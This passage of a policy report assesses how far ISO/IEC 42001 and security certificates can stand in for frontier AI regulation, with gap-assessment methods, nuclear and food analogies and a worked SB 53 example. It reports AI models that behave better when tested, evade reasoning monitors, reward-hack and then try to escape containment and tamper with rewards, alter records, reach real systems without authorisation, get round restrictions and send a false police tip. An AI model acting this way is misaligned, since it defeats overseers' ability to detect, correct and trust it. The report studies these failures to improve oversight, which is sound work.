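Developers also change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among its changes. The new thresholds may be better, and developers are supposed to revise their criteria under a management system. But an auditor would check that the right people approved the new thresholds, not whether they are safe.

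Experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects AI-driven research to become a possible concern once it doubles the pace of progress. The company concluded in August that this had not happened, though with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive access to non-public data, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A certification auditor would presumably have found complete records stating that they had not.

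Outside ratings show that a developer's published safety framework can still be poor. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored several developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in July 2025. Anthropic received the highest score, 35 out of 100, according to Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025). Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, acknowledged in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) that writing the plans down had been a big step for many companies, but said many plans were still far from adequate. These scores predate the American frontier laws, and developers have since rewritten their frameworks.

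### Models that behave differently under test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which researchers call evaluation awareness. An auditor at the imaginary developer would find that staff ran the promised behaviour tests, graded the answers and followed up on the bad ones. But the records would look the same whether the good answers reflected the model's usual behaviour or its recognition of the test.

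Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its own risk assessment. It warns in the August report that evaluation awareness may be more common, and its models better at covert action, than it believes. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

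Anthropic has rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, as low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside assessment of that rating, written for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

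A finding that risk is low because a model's capabilities are weak becomes less reassuring with each more capable model, but a three-year certificate is not conditional on capabilities staying weak.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A certification auditor, unlike the reviewers, would have seen staff at work and the logs behind the summaries. But the auditor would have been checking whether Anthropic followed its procedures for assessing misalignment, and the reviewers doubted that those procedures could detect misalignment.

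Training can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in artificial environments, and an automatic grader rewards it for success. Sometimes the model finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化* (2026), Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in February while training Claude Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed every environment. More than 10% had reward hacking, broken tasks or configuration errors.

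Anthropic then tested the effect of this by deliberately training a model on 80 of its real environments where reward hacking had occurred or was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its restricted environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor the models Anthropic had released behaved comparably. The company does not regard reward hacking as the only cause of misalignment. An auditor may struggle to spot this fault because the training log can look healthy, with graded tasks and rising scores.

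Models may also produce some of the records that an auditor samples. Anthropic has published case studies of agents altering records and mislabelling transcripts, to help developers measure and guard against such failures. In a June 2026 progress report, METR said it had found weaknesses when testing a developer's internal monitoring. An auditor who asks for the log of flagged incidents should therefore also ask whether a person or a model flagged them, and who checked the flagging.

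### Harm before release

The published scopes of AI developers' certificates mostly match the products those developers sell. If the imaginary developer's scope covers only its commercial service, the auditors will examine how staff approve changes to that service, but they will have no reason to open the logs of a test on an unreleased model.

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without the usual safeguards against misuse, as is standard in such tests. The testers had told them they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the environment was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems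 during testing* (2026).

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not begin reviewing transcripts until 23 July. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. An automatic scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those more closely and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

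Audit sampling would have had little chance of finding them. Suppose an auditor had picked 1,000 of the first 141,000 transcripts at random, and each of the three incidents took up one transcript. The chance of picking at least one of them would have been:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,000)³ ≈ 2%

An auditor who knew where to look would do much better, but at that point nobody at the company knew either.

In October, Anthropic reported further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of the company's smaller models had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.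 Anthropic described the impact as minimal. Ryan reported that by November Anthropic had paused many evaluations that give models internet access and was monitoring, in real time, the web-search tests that still needed a connection.

These harms were small compared with the catastrophes that American frontier laws are meant to prevent. But some of the models involved were not yet on sale, and some of the cases came from Anthropic's own use of its models. A review that begins at release would have missed those cases.

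Internal use is also growing. SiliconANGLE reported that by mid-July, Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model called Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. An error or hidden fault in such a model could spread to its successors through the code and data it produces. An ordinary certification audit has no equivalent to the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part early in 2026. The pilot assessed misalignment risks from agents inside these companies.

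Extending the certificate's scope to internal use would help only to the extent that the company has written rules on it. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI safety, complained that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor checking internal use against the framework would find no binding rule that the company could breach. However, Anthropic's August report describes a review process for models before internal deployment, which a certifier with a wide enough scope could examine.

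### Theft of model weights

Developers would offer ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports as evidence that their weights are secure. Under ISO/IEC 27001, auditors check that the company has assessed its own information risks, chosen controls to treat them and put those controls into practice. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, accountants might check a sample of staff accounts to confirm that a manager approved each one and that the company closed the accounts of people who left. Neither audit specifies how strong an attacker the controls must stop.

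*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each would probably defeat. RAND did not rate certificates, so the last column of this table is an inference from what the two audits test.

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | What ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2 can show, if the weights are in scope |
|---|---|---|
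| SL1 | Amateurs | Good evidence of basic protection |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | Fairly good evidence, especially from a Type II report |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | That staff screening and access reviews take place, not that they would stop a determined insider |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states' cyber services | Very little |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Almost nothing |

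The evidence does not extend to the upper levels because neither audit requires the auditors to attack the system. A company may hire people to try to break in and show the auditors their report, but it decides how skilled the attackers are, how long they have and what they may access. A state intelligence service that wants a particular model can spend months trying to steal it, recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery.

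Surve and colleagues note that for industrial control systems, such as those in power stations, ISO/IEC 27001 covers the management of information security, while a separate series of standards, IEC 62443, covers their architecture and sets security levels for them. A regulator of AI developers could use RAND's security levels in a similar way, but an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate does not place a company at any of them.

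Anthropic, which holds that certificate, has said that the industry needs more. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the 2026 version of the policy names SL4 and recommends protecting weights against insiders, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic has not committed to everything it recommends for others.

Attackers are also getting better tools. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice. If such models spread, criminal groups may be able to carry out attacks that only states could before. Controls that passed an audit in 2025 may no longer be enough, even if staff still operate them correctly.

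There is less evidence of actual thefts. A state that had copied a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know. The test incidents at Anthropic are relevant to how much trust a security certificate deserves, though they are not evidence that its weights were exposed, since the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to sensitive internal systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and conceded that it should not have relied on a single layer of defence. Anthropic was certified, and it was wrong for months about whether a test environment was connected to the internet.

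### A year between audits

Suppose Anthropic's certifier visited in January 2026, a year after the company's first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and planned to return in January 2027. Between the two visits, Anthropic would have introduced Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, made Mythos-class models generally available and started using Model 2 internally. Mythos Preview was the first Claude model that could find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities. Until the second visit, the auditors' latest report would describe how Anthropic managed earlier models, which could not do this.

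AI development is probably speeding up. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate, from November 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also found that the company's progress on benchmarks over the past year appeared to match that of the two years to October 2025. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, and Anthropic's redactions kept them from publishing more detailed estimates. If METR's estimate is roughly right, a certifier would now have to visit every six months to see no more change between visits than a yearly auditor used to see.

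Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want findings to come with stated conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They would keep periodic audits for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. This division seems fair, though a developer's written rules can also change quickly. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its scaling policy with version 3.0 in early 2026 and had changed two of its thresholds again by August.

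More frequent visits would not catch every failure. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automatic filters, that guard against chemical and biological misuse. An annual certifier would have had about an eleven-in-twelve chance of visiting during such a gap, but would have found it only if someone had tested the filters or compared where they should run with where they did.

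### What a certifier could reply

Certifiers have a good answer to most of these criticisms. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can show that named people are responsible for risks, that records exist, and that the company corrects its mistakes. It is unfair to blame a management system standard for not measuring a model's knowledge of pathogens or ranking a company's defences against foreign spies, since it was not written to do the work of a laboratory or a team of hackers.

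After the incidents at Anthropic, the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it identified the first suspect transcripts. It notified the affected parties, widened its search, moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and introduced a system that blocks a model's attempts to reach the internet and alerts a person. It now asks testing partners to verify their environments before an evaluation starts. A certification auditor would recognise this as the kind of corrective action clause 10 requires. The company could respond this way only because it had kept the transcripts, and a developer without such records might still believe that nothing had happened.

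A company can have the records without the habits that make them useful. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In his resignation essay, quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to go deeper than specific rules or new laws, to their culture. This is one person's account of one company, but he wrote the kind of document an auditor would read.

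CEDAR-42001, an audit method developed by Surve and colleagues, offers a way to credit a certificate only for what it shows. For each audit question, the method records the conformity finding separately from the strength of the assurance. In the first stage, the assessor's entries lead to one of five results: conformity, an opportunity for improvement, a minor nonconformity, a major nonconformity, or "not assessed". The second stage cannot change that result.

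The second stage begins by identifying the part of the system that the practice governs, from sensors and control software to human supervision. The assessor then gives the practice a score from 0 to 4 on each of five points:

- how well the evidence for it can be traced
- how consistently staff carry it out
- whether anyone monitors it
- whether it improves
- how well it connects with the other parts of the system

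These scores produce a maturity level, which the method compares with a target that rises with the harm a failure could cause. If the level is below the target, the method recommends an action, which may be a technical test.

The researchers applied this method to the public record of the Cruise robotaxi accident. It linked the documented concerns to the taxi's perception, decision-making and remote human supervision, whereas an ordinary list of findings under the standard's clauses would not show where in the taxi the problem lay. It also covered governance, because investigations had found failures in how the company communicated and reported the accident. Separating these parts matters because harm may appear in one part when the weakness began in another. Where the public record did not establish a practice, the researchers marked it "not assessed" and did not assume that Cruise lacked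 it.

This method would produce two entries for the imaginary developer's weapons test. The first would record conformity, because staff planned the test, ran it and signed the result. A regulator who read only the certificate would learn only about this entry. The second might record low maturity, because nobody monitors whether the test still distinguishes between models, and recommend that outside specialists repeat the test with harder questions.

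The method always gives the same recommendation for the same scores, but it still depends on judgement because two assessors may score the same practice differently. It was designed for vehicles, robots and other machines, so its categories would need changing for a language model. Its stated limits are that it does not estimate how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness and does not replace technical security testing. It can show where the audit evidence is too thin for the risk, but someone with the right skills still has to test the model or try to steal its weights.

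## How is a gap assessment carried out?

Few specialists can test a frontier model or its defences against theft, so a regulator wants to use them only for questions that a certificate leaves open. A gap assessment identifies those questions. The US nuclear industry has a detailed written procedure for gap assessments, because power companies want to buy safety equipment from ordinary industrial suppliers that already hold an ISO 9001 quality certificate. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Utilization of ISO 9001 and Other Non-nuclear Suppliers for Safety-related Applications* (2025) explains how a buyer compares such a supplier with the quality rules of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

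The buyer's team works much as auditors do, but it lists gaps instead of findings against the supplier. A regulator should also distinguish gaps from findings. A gap means that the certificate gives too little evidence, or none, that the company meets a requirement. The company may still meet it in a department that no auditor visited.

### Six steps

The regulator first lists the requirements in its own rules, splitting them until each item covers a single thing. The NRC's quality rules, known as Appendix B, have 18 criteria, which the Nuclear Energy Institute split into 44 requirements. American frontier AI laws need to be split in the same way. They call for a developer to review its tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. Those are two requirements, since a company could review every release and never review a model its engineers had been using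 for months. The regulator starts from the law because starting from the standard's clauses, though quicker, would miss anything that the law requires and the standard omits.

The regulator checks the certificate's scope, audit date and issuer. If the scope excludes the research division, every requirement about unreleased models is a gap, even if the standard covers it. The date of the last audit matters more than the expiry date, because an audit in February is no evidence of how the company handled a model it built that June. To check the issuer, the regulator looks up the certificate in the certifier's directory, confirms the certifier's accreditation and asks who was on the audit team.

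**The regulator maps each requirement to a clause or control.** It needs the company's statement of applicability, which shows which controls the company left out, because those controls cannot meet any requirement. One requirement may need several clauses, and Dhiman notes that a duty about a single AI system may also need its own record.

In a gap assessment, the regulator judges the evidence behind the certificate. Suppose a law requires developers to respond to safety incidents. Reading the company's procedure tells an auditor only that it exists, while tracing five incidents from the first alert to the repair also shows that staff use it. Someone would have to stage an incident to learn whether staff would notice one. The Nuclear Energy Institute wants the buyer's team to verify that a supplier carries out its quality programme effectively, not just read the manuals. A regulator can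 seldom tell from the certificate how the auditor checked the company's practice, so it needs the full audit report.

**Grade the match.** Three grades are enough:

- *Full*: the standard asks for what the law asks for, the audit covered the relevant part of the company, and the auditors saw staff doing it.
- *Partial*: the audit supports only some of this.
- *None*: the audit gives no useful evidence on the requirement.

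Two people should grade separately and write down their reasons. Where they disagree, the law or the audit report is often vague, and the regulator should find that out before relying on either.

**The regulator decides how to fill each gap.** If the standard omits something, the regulator can write a supplement, an extra requirement for certified companies, as the Coast Guard did for ships. If the company probably has the evidence but the auditors did not report it, requesting documents is easiest. Finding out what a model can do requires testing it. Direct inspection suits matters that depend on how staff behave, or that a company has a reason to hide. In the nuclear procedure, the buyer writes its supplementary requirements into the contract and then audits the supplier periodically to check that it follows them.

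The team needs to understand both auditing and the technology being assessed. The Nuclear Energy Institute wants a qualified lead auditor with enough experience of nuclear regulation to judge whether a supplier's controls satisfy Appendix B, and technical specialists where the supplier's engineering is in question. An AI regulator would likewise need someone who can read an audit report critically and someone who has run dangerous-capability tests. Some regulators let companies do the mapping themselves. FedRAMP does this, and the European Commission suggests it to developers that have not signed the Code of Practice. In these cases, the regulator should repeat at least the rows where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

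### Where a crosswalk misleads

A crosswalk is a table that pairs clauses in one document with clauses on the same subject in another. The annex that links EN 18286 to ISO/IEC 42001 is one example, and consultants sell many more. A good crosswalk saves the regulator days of reading, but it completes only the mapping step. A company that presents one as proof of compliance has skipped the evidence and grading steps, and probably the scoping step too.

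The nuclear comparison shows that requirements with matching titles can differ in substance. ISO 9001 and Appendix B both require a manufacturer to verify its designs, but Appendix B also requires that the verification be independent and that any prototype test use the most adverse conditions. Under ISO 9001, the engineer who designed a valve may also check it. The Nuclear Energy Institute found nine gaps in all. ISO 9001 addresses the subject of each one, so comparing titles alone would have shown nine matches.

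Dhiman calls the crosswalks now in common use for AI incomplete and, in places, misleading, because they treat different kinds of documents as substitutes. Differing definitions of risk are a particular problem. Under the EU's AI Act, a system can be high-risk because its purpose is on a list, even if the company has measured the remaining risk and found it modest. Dhiman proposes recording both the legal classification and the company's finding, and never letting a favourable finding replace the legal classification. Similarly, if a developer's risk assessment under clause 6 of ISO/IEC 42001 rates weapons misuse as "low" by the company's own criteria, a frontier AI regulator still has to assess whether the model could contribute to the harms defined in the statute.

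### Nuclear suppliers: how many gaps?

Engineers have compared ISO 9001 with Appendix B for over thirty years without agreeing on the number of gaps. *ISO 9000 and 10CFR50, appendix B*, a 1993 conference paper, described the proof of conformance to the two as "in large part identical". Ten years later the agency's staff compared the 2000 edition of ISO 9001 with Appendix B in the NRC's *Approaches for Adopting More Widely Accepted International Quality Standards* (2003), a paper also known as SECY-03-0117. According to Sims (2025), in *ISO Quality Management System*, they found the ISO standard less definite on five subjects:

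- design controls
- software controls
- control of configurations and of items that fail to conform
- internal and external audits
- the training, qualification and evaluation of staff

The staff declined to accept the standard alone. They concluded that a plant operator could buy safety-related items from an ISO 9001 supplier if it added controls under its own quality programme, and they expected supplementary requirements. Sims, of the engineering firm Jensen Hughes, gives much the same advice today, that a certificate can simplify supplier approval but a buyer should not rely on the certificate alone.

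Also in 2003, EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, compared the same two documents and found one definite gap, on independent inspection, although it noted that Appendix B was more explicit. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), working with the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, found nine. Some of the variation in these counts may come from changes to ISO 9001, but much of it probably comes from how finely each team split the rules and how strictly it read them. For example, NEI counted a gap where Appendix B states that a supplier stays responsible for work it delegates and ISO 9001 only implies it, which a less strict reader would have accepted.

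The same nine gaps also produce very different percentages:

| What is counted | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements that ISO 9001 meets | 35 of 44 | 80% |
| Criteria without any gap | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Requirements met in a way that also matches usual nuclear practice | 12 of 44 | 27% |

The last row is easy to misread. For 23 of the 35 requirements that ISO 9001 meets, the Institute thought a buyer might still want extra controls, because suppliers outside the industry often work differently. It did not regard these as breaches of Appendix B. But a buyer told only that ISO 9001 meets 80% of the requirements would not expect to have 32 to consider, the 23 above plus the nine it does not meet. Nor would the buyer know that the nine include independent checking of designs.

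The Institute represents the industry that wants more suppliers, so it had an interest in a short list. It asked the NRC to endorse the procedure in May 2025 (Nichol, 2025, *Request for Endorsement and Fee Exemption for NEI 22-04, Revision 0*). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME, 2025) asked the agency to refuse, arguing that the change would weaken design control and audits, and that the 2003 paper had found ISO 9001 insufficiently rigorous for safety-related uses "unless extensively supplemented". ASME has an interest too, because it publishes NQA-1, the quality standard that the NRC endorses. Both sides agree that the ISO certificate needs supplements but differ on whether buyers would write good ones. In early 2026 NRC staff were still reviewing the procedure (Diaz-Castillo, *NRC QA Update*).

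The NRC has sometimes assessed the gap between standards by inspecting a supplier. A French company, Framatome, built a reactor vessel head for the North Anna nuclear plant to French and international quality standards. *Vendor Inspections for Component Suppliers* (Barrett and Boger, 2003), a memo by two NRC directors, reports that an inspection established that those standards were at least equivalent to Appendix B. Inspecting a supplier is expensive, but it shows whether the standard works in that factory, which comparing the texts cannot do.

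A regulator can also close a gap by changing its own requirements. On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed an alternative set of quality rules that it described as internationally aligned. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* calls these rules Appendix T and makes them voluntary. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent advisers, supports Appendix T but notes two limits. Only a plant that repeats an earlier design, with no change to its safety equipment, could use it. Where an industry standard falls short of Appendix T, the applicant must deal with the gap. So even under rules written to resemble the international standards, the company seeking approval would still have to compare the industry standard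 with the NRC's requirements.

### Food: a comparison of standards only

In its food pilot, the FDA deliberately limited the comparison to whether private schemes' standards covered two of its regulations. These schemes audit food plants and farms for supermarkets and importers. One regulation requires food manufacturers to analyse hazards and prevent them, and the other sets safety rules for growing fruit and vegetables. FDA specialists compared the texts using templates.

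On 17 July 2023 the FDA (2023) announced that it had found four standards "aligned", meaning that they addressed the relevant technical parts of a regulation, though not in identical words. Each standard was aligned only when combined with an addendum on the American rules, similar to the supplements that nuclear buyers write. The finding for the farm standard excluded the regulation's parts on agricultural water and sprouts.

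The FDA did not assess how well auditors applied the standards. *Alignment of Third-Party Food Safety Standards with Food Safety Regulations* (2023), the FDA's letter to the organisation behind the FSSC 22000 scheme, states that reviewers did not assess auditor training or conflict-of-interest policies, both of which were in doubt after the peanut butter outbreak. The FDA therefore decided that audits under the aligned standards would not replace government inspections, though they might help it decide where to inspect first.

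A comparison can also easily go out of date, because the FDA's finding applies only to the versions it reviewed. The letter is unclear about which versions those are. It lists version 5.1 as the addendum that the scheme submitted, but version 3 as the one that the FDA found aligned. A company relying on the letter would need to ask which document its auditor should use.

The FDA ended the pilot after four positive findings because it lacked the resources to review more standards. Smaller regulators could face the same problem, though the assessment takes less work in AI. One careful comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with a frontier law would serve for every developer certified to the same edition of the standard. The regulator would then have to repeat only the checks on scope, evidence and date for each of the few companies involved.

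### A worked example

Suppose the imaginary developer offers a regulator its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the statement of applicability and the latest audit report. The certificate covers the developer's commercial products but not its research division, which trains the models, runs the dangerous-capability tests and keeps the unreleased weights. The frontier AI framework is one of the management system's documents, so the auditors have read it. For simplicity, the certifier is accredited, the developer has left out no controls, and the last audit took place after the newest release.

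The regulator compares this evidence with the ten matters that California's SB 53 requires a framework to cover. It checks whether the developer does these things in practice and whether the framework describes them. The grades are the author's own reading, not that of any regulator, certifier or court.

| Statutory element | Closest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of standards and best practices | The whole standard | Full | The certificate shows that the developer follows an international standard |
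| Capability thresholds and tests | Risk criteria in clause 6; control on verification and validation | Partial | The auditors read the thresholds, but the research division runs the tests |
| Mitigations | Risk treatment in clauses 6 and 8 | Partial | The auditors saw safeguards on the commercial service but did not try to defeat them |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | Life cycle controls | Partial | The auditors sampled release decisions but not internal use |
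| Third-party assessment of risks and mitigations | None | None | The certifier assessed the management system, not catastrophic risk |
| Updating the framework | Documents in clause 7; management review in clause 9 | Full | The auditors traced changes to a review and a signature |
| Protecting unreleased weights | No specific control | None | The weights are on a research cluster outside the scope |
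| Critical safety incidents | Corrective action in clause 10; control on telling users about incidents | Partial | The auditors saw incidents in the commercial service only |
| Governance that makes staff follow the framework | Leadership in clause 5; internal audit in clause 9 | Partial | The auditors checked roles and internal audits for products, not for research |
| Catastrophic risk from internal use | Controls on the use of AI systems | None | Most internal use takes place in the research division |

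The ten elements therefore receive two full grades, five partial and three none. A consultant who wanted a single figure could count the eight elements for which ISO/IEC 42001 has a related clause and report that the standard "covers 80%" of the law. Counting only the elements graded full or partial gives 70%. Claims that a standard covers 70–80% of a law can come from either method, and both count partial matches as full ones.

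A fairer calculation gives 1 point for a full grade, half a point for a partial grade and nothing for none:

share covered = sum of (weight × points) ÷ sum of weights

With equal weights, the result is (2 × 1 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 4.5 ÷ 10, or 45%.

Equal weighting gives a description of the company's use of standards the same importance as preventing model theft. Thresholds and tests, mitigations, the protection of model weights, and internal use are the four elements closest to catastrophic harm. If each of these counts three times as much as each of the other six, the maximum score is 4 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 18 points. The two full grades contribute 2 points in total. Thresholds and mitigations, both partial, contribute 1.5 points each, and the other three partial grades contribute 0.5 each. The total is 6.5 points out of 18, or 36%.

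A reader could reasonably object to the factor of three, or to giving half a point for a partial grade. If only full grades count, the certificate covers 20% of the law with equal weights and 11% with the heavier ones. The same grades can therefore support figures from 11% to 80%, depending on scoring choices that a single percentage doesn't show. A percentage also lets strengths offset unrelated weaknesses, even though perfect version control for the framework does not make the model weights any harder to steal. In this example, none of the four most dangerous elements has a full grade, and a regulator would learn more from that than from any of the averages.

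The grades also depend heavily on the scope. If the certifier extended the certificate to the research division and found the same good practice there, release and internal reviews would get a full grade, and so would governance. Internal use and the protection of weights would probably rise from none to partial, because the auditors would see how the developer had assessed those risks. The equal-weight figure would rise from 45% to 65%, and the weighted one from 36% to 58%. Thresholds and mitigations would stay partial, because the auditors would still not judge whether the tests are hard enough or the safeguards strong enough.

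### What the regulator would ask for

The regulator can skip further questions about updates to the framework and the use of standards. For the other eight elements it would send the developer a supplement, in which each request suits the kind of gap:

- **Reviews (documents).** The signed review for every model that staff used extensively before its release, with the date on which that use began.
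- **Incidents (documents).** The research division's incident log for the past year, with a note of whether a person or a model flagged each entry, and a random sample of transcripts that nobody flagged.
- **Governance (documents and interviews).** The names of those who can stop a release, any occasion on which someone tried to, and interviews with the people involved.
- **Thresholds and tests (test).** The questions, methods and raw results of the weapons tests on the newest model, after which outside specialists would repeat the tests with harder questions.
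- **Mitigations (test).** Access for an outside team that tries to get past the safeguards on the commercial service and reports to the regulator and the developer at the same time.
- **Third-party assessment (supplementary requirement).** An assessor with no financial interest in the developer, who judges the catastrophic risks themselves and how well the mitigations work.
- **Unreleased weights (inspection).** A visit to the research cluster, where inspectors compare the list of people who may copy the weights with the access logs. If the developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the cluster, they can start from that audit report.
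- **Internal use (inspection).** A look at what the newest model can reach inside the company, such as code, credentials and the internet, and at who reads the records of what it did.

Some frontier laws may not give the regulator the power to demand all of this, but a developer that wants credit for its certificate has a reason to agree to it.

The regulator should send the document requests first, because the replies are quick to read and can change the rest of the list. If the signed reviews are thorough, that element moves to a full grade and no inspector needs to ask about it again. If the developer cannot produce a review for a model that its engineers used for three months, the regulator may have found a breach of the law, not just a gap in the certificate.

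## When should a regulator accept a certificate, and for how much of its review?

In the worked example, a gap assessment left eight of the ten legal elements open, and someone has to examine them. For much of 2026, American politicians, companies and campaigners have argued over who should do this kind of work. They mostly discuss new assessments designed for frontier AI, not the ISO certificates that developers already hold, but in both cases officials must decide how far to rely on someone else's check.

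### Private verifiers or government reviewers

Fathom, an American nonprofit, developed the model behind the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations (IVOs). Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets the safety outcomes and licensed private organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet them. Developers volunteer for verification in return for a trusted signal and more legal certainty. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, kept the licensing but would make assessment compulsory for the largest developers. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations.

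Its main argument is that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Fathom (2026) praised them for not writing a single testing method into the statute. A law that named the best tests of 2025 would now require some that are too easy for the newest models. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also likes the bill's division between yearly compliance audits and IVO assessments. He compares a compliance audit to a professor glancing at an essay to check that it is complete, and an IVO assessment to the much longer task of judging its argument.

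The usual objection is that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them, which LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls a key design flaw in several IVO schemes. King expects reputation to keep verifiers honest, since no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But developers may not want a strict verifier either, so a reputation for leniency could also attract business.

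The Commerce Department could revoke an IVO's licence for carelessness, but it would first have to find out about it. The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the department order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. That power would be valuable if officials used it routinely rather than waiting for a scandal. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps early. As introduced, the bill would let Commerce suspend a model only when catastrophe is imminent, and Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days.

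Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to examine AI models itself. His main argument, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, is that outside testers are useful to developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Under his American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November with Republican Mike Lawler, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days, and could take 30 more, to look for capabilities that help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally release the model only if they followed the agency's recommendations.

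He is probably right about clearances. A private tester without access to secret information about weapons cannot easily tell whether a model's answer fills a gap that has held real attackers back. Capacity is more doubtful, and the bill allows for delay by letting a developer release its model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. A review tied to release would also come too late to prevent harm during testing or internal use.

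Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh doubt that federal agencies will stay neutral and expert enough for the job. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened their independence and exposed them to more partisan influence. Garcia and Siegel Singh would have the government oversee private auditors instead.

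### Deeper audits, and who pays for them

Brundage and colleagues think the depth of an audit matters as much as who does it. Their *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

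*Frontier AI Auditing* describes AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. AAL-2, its near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

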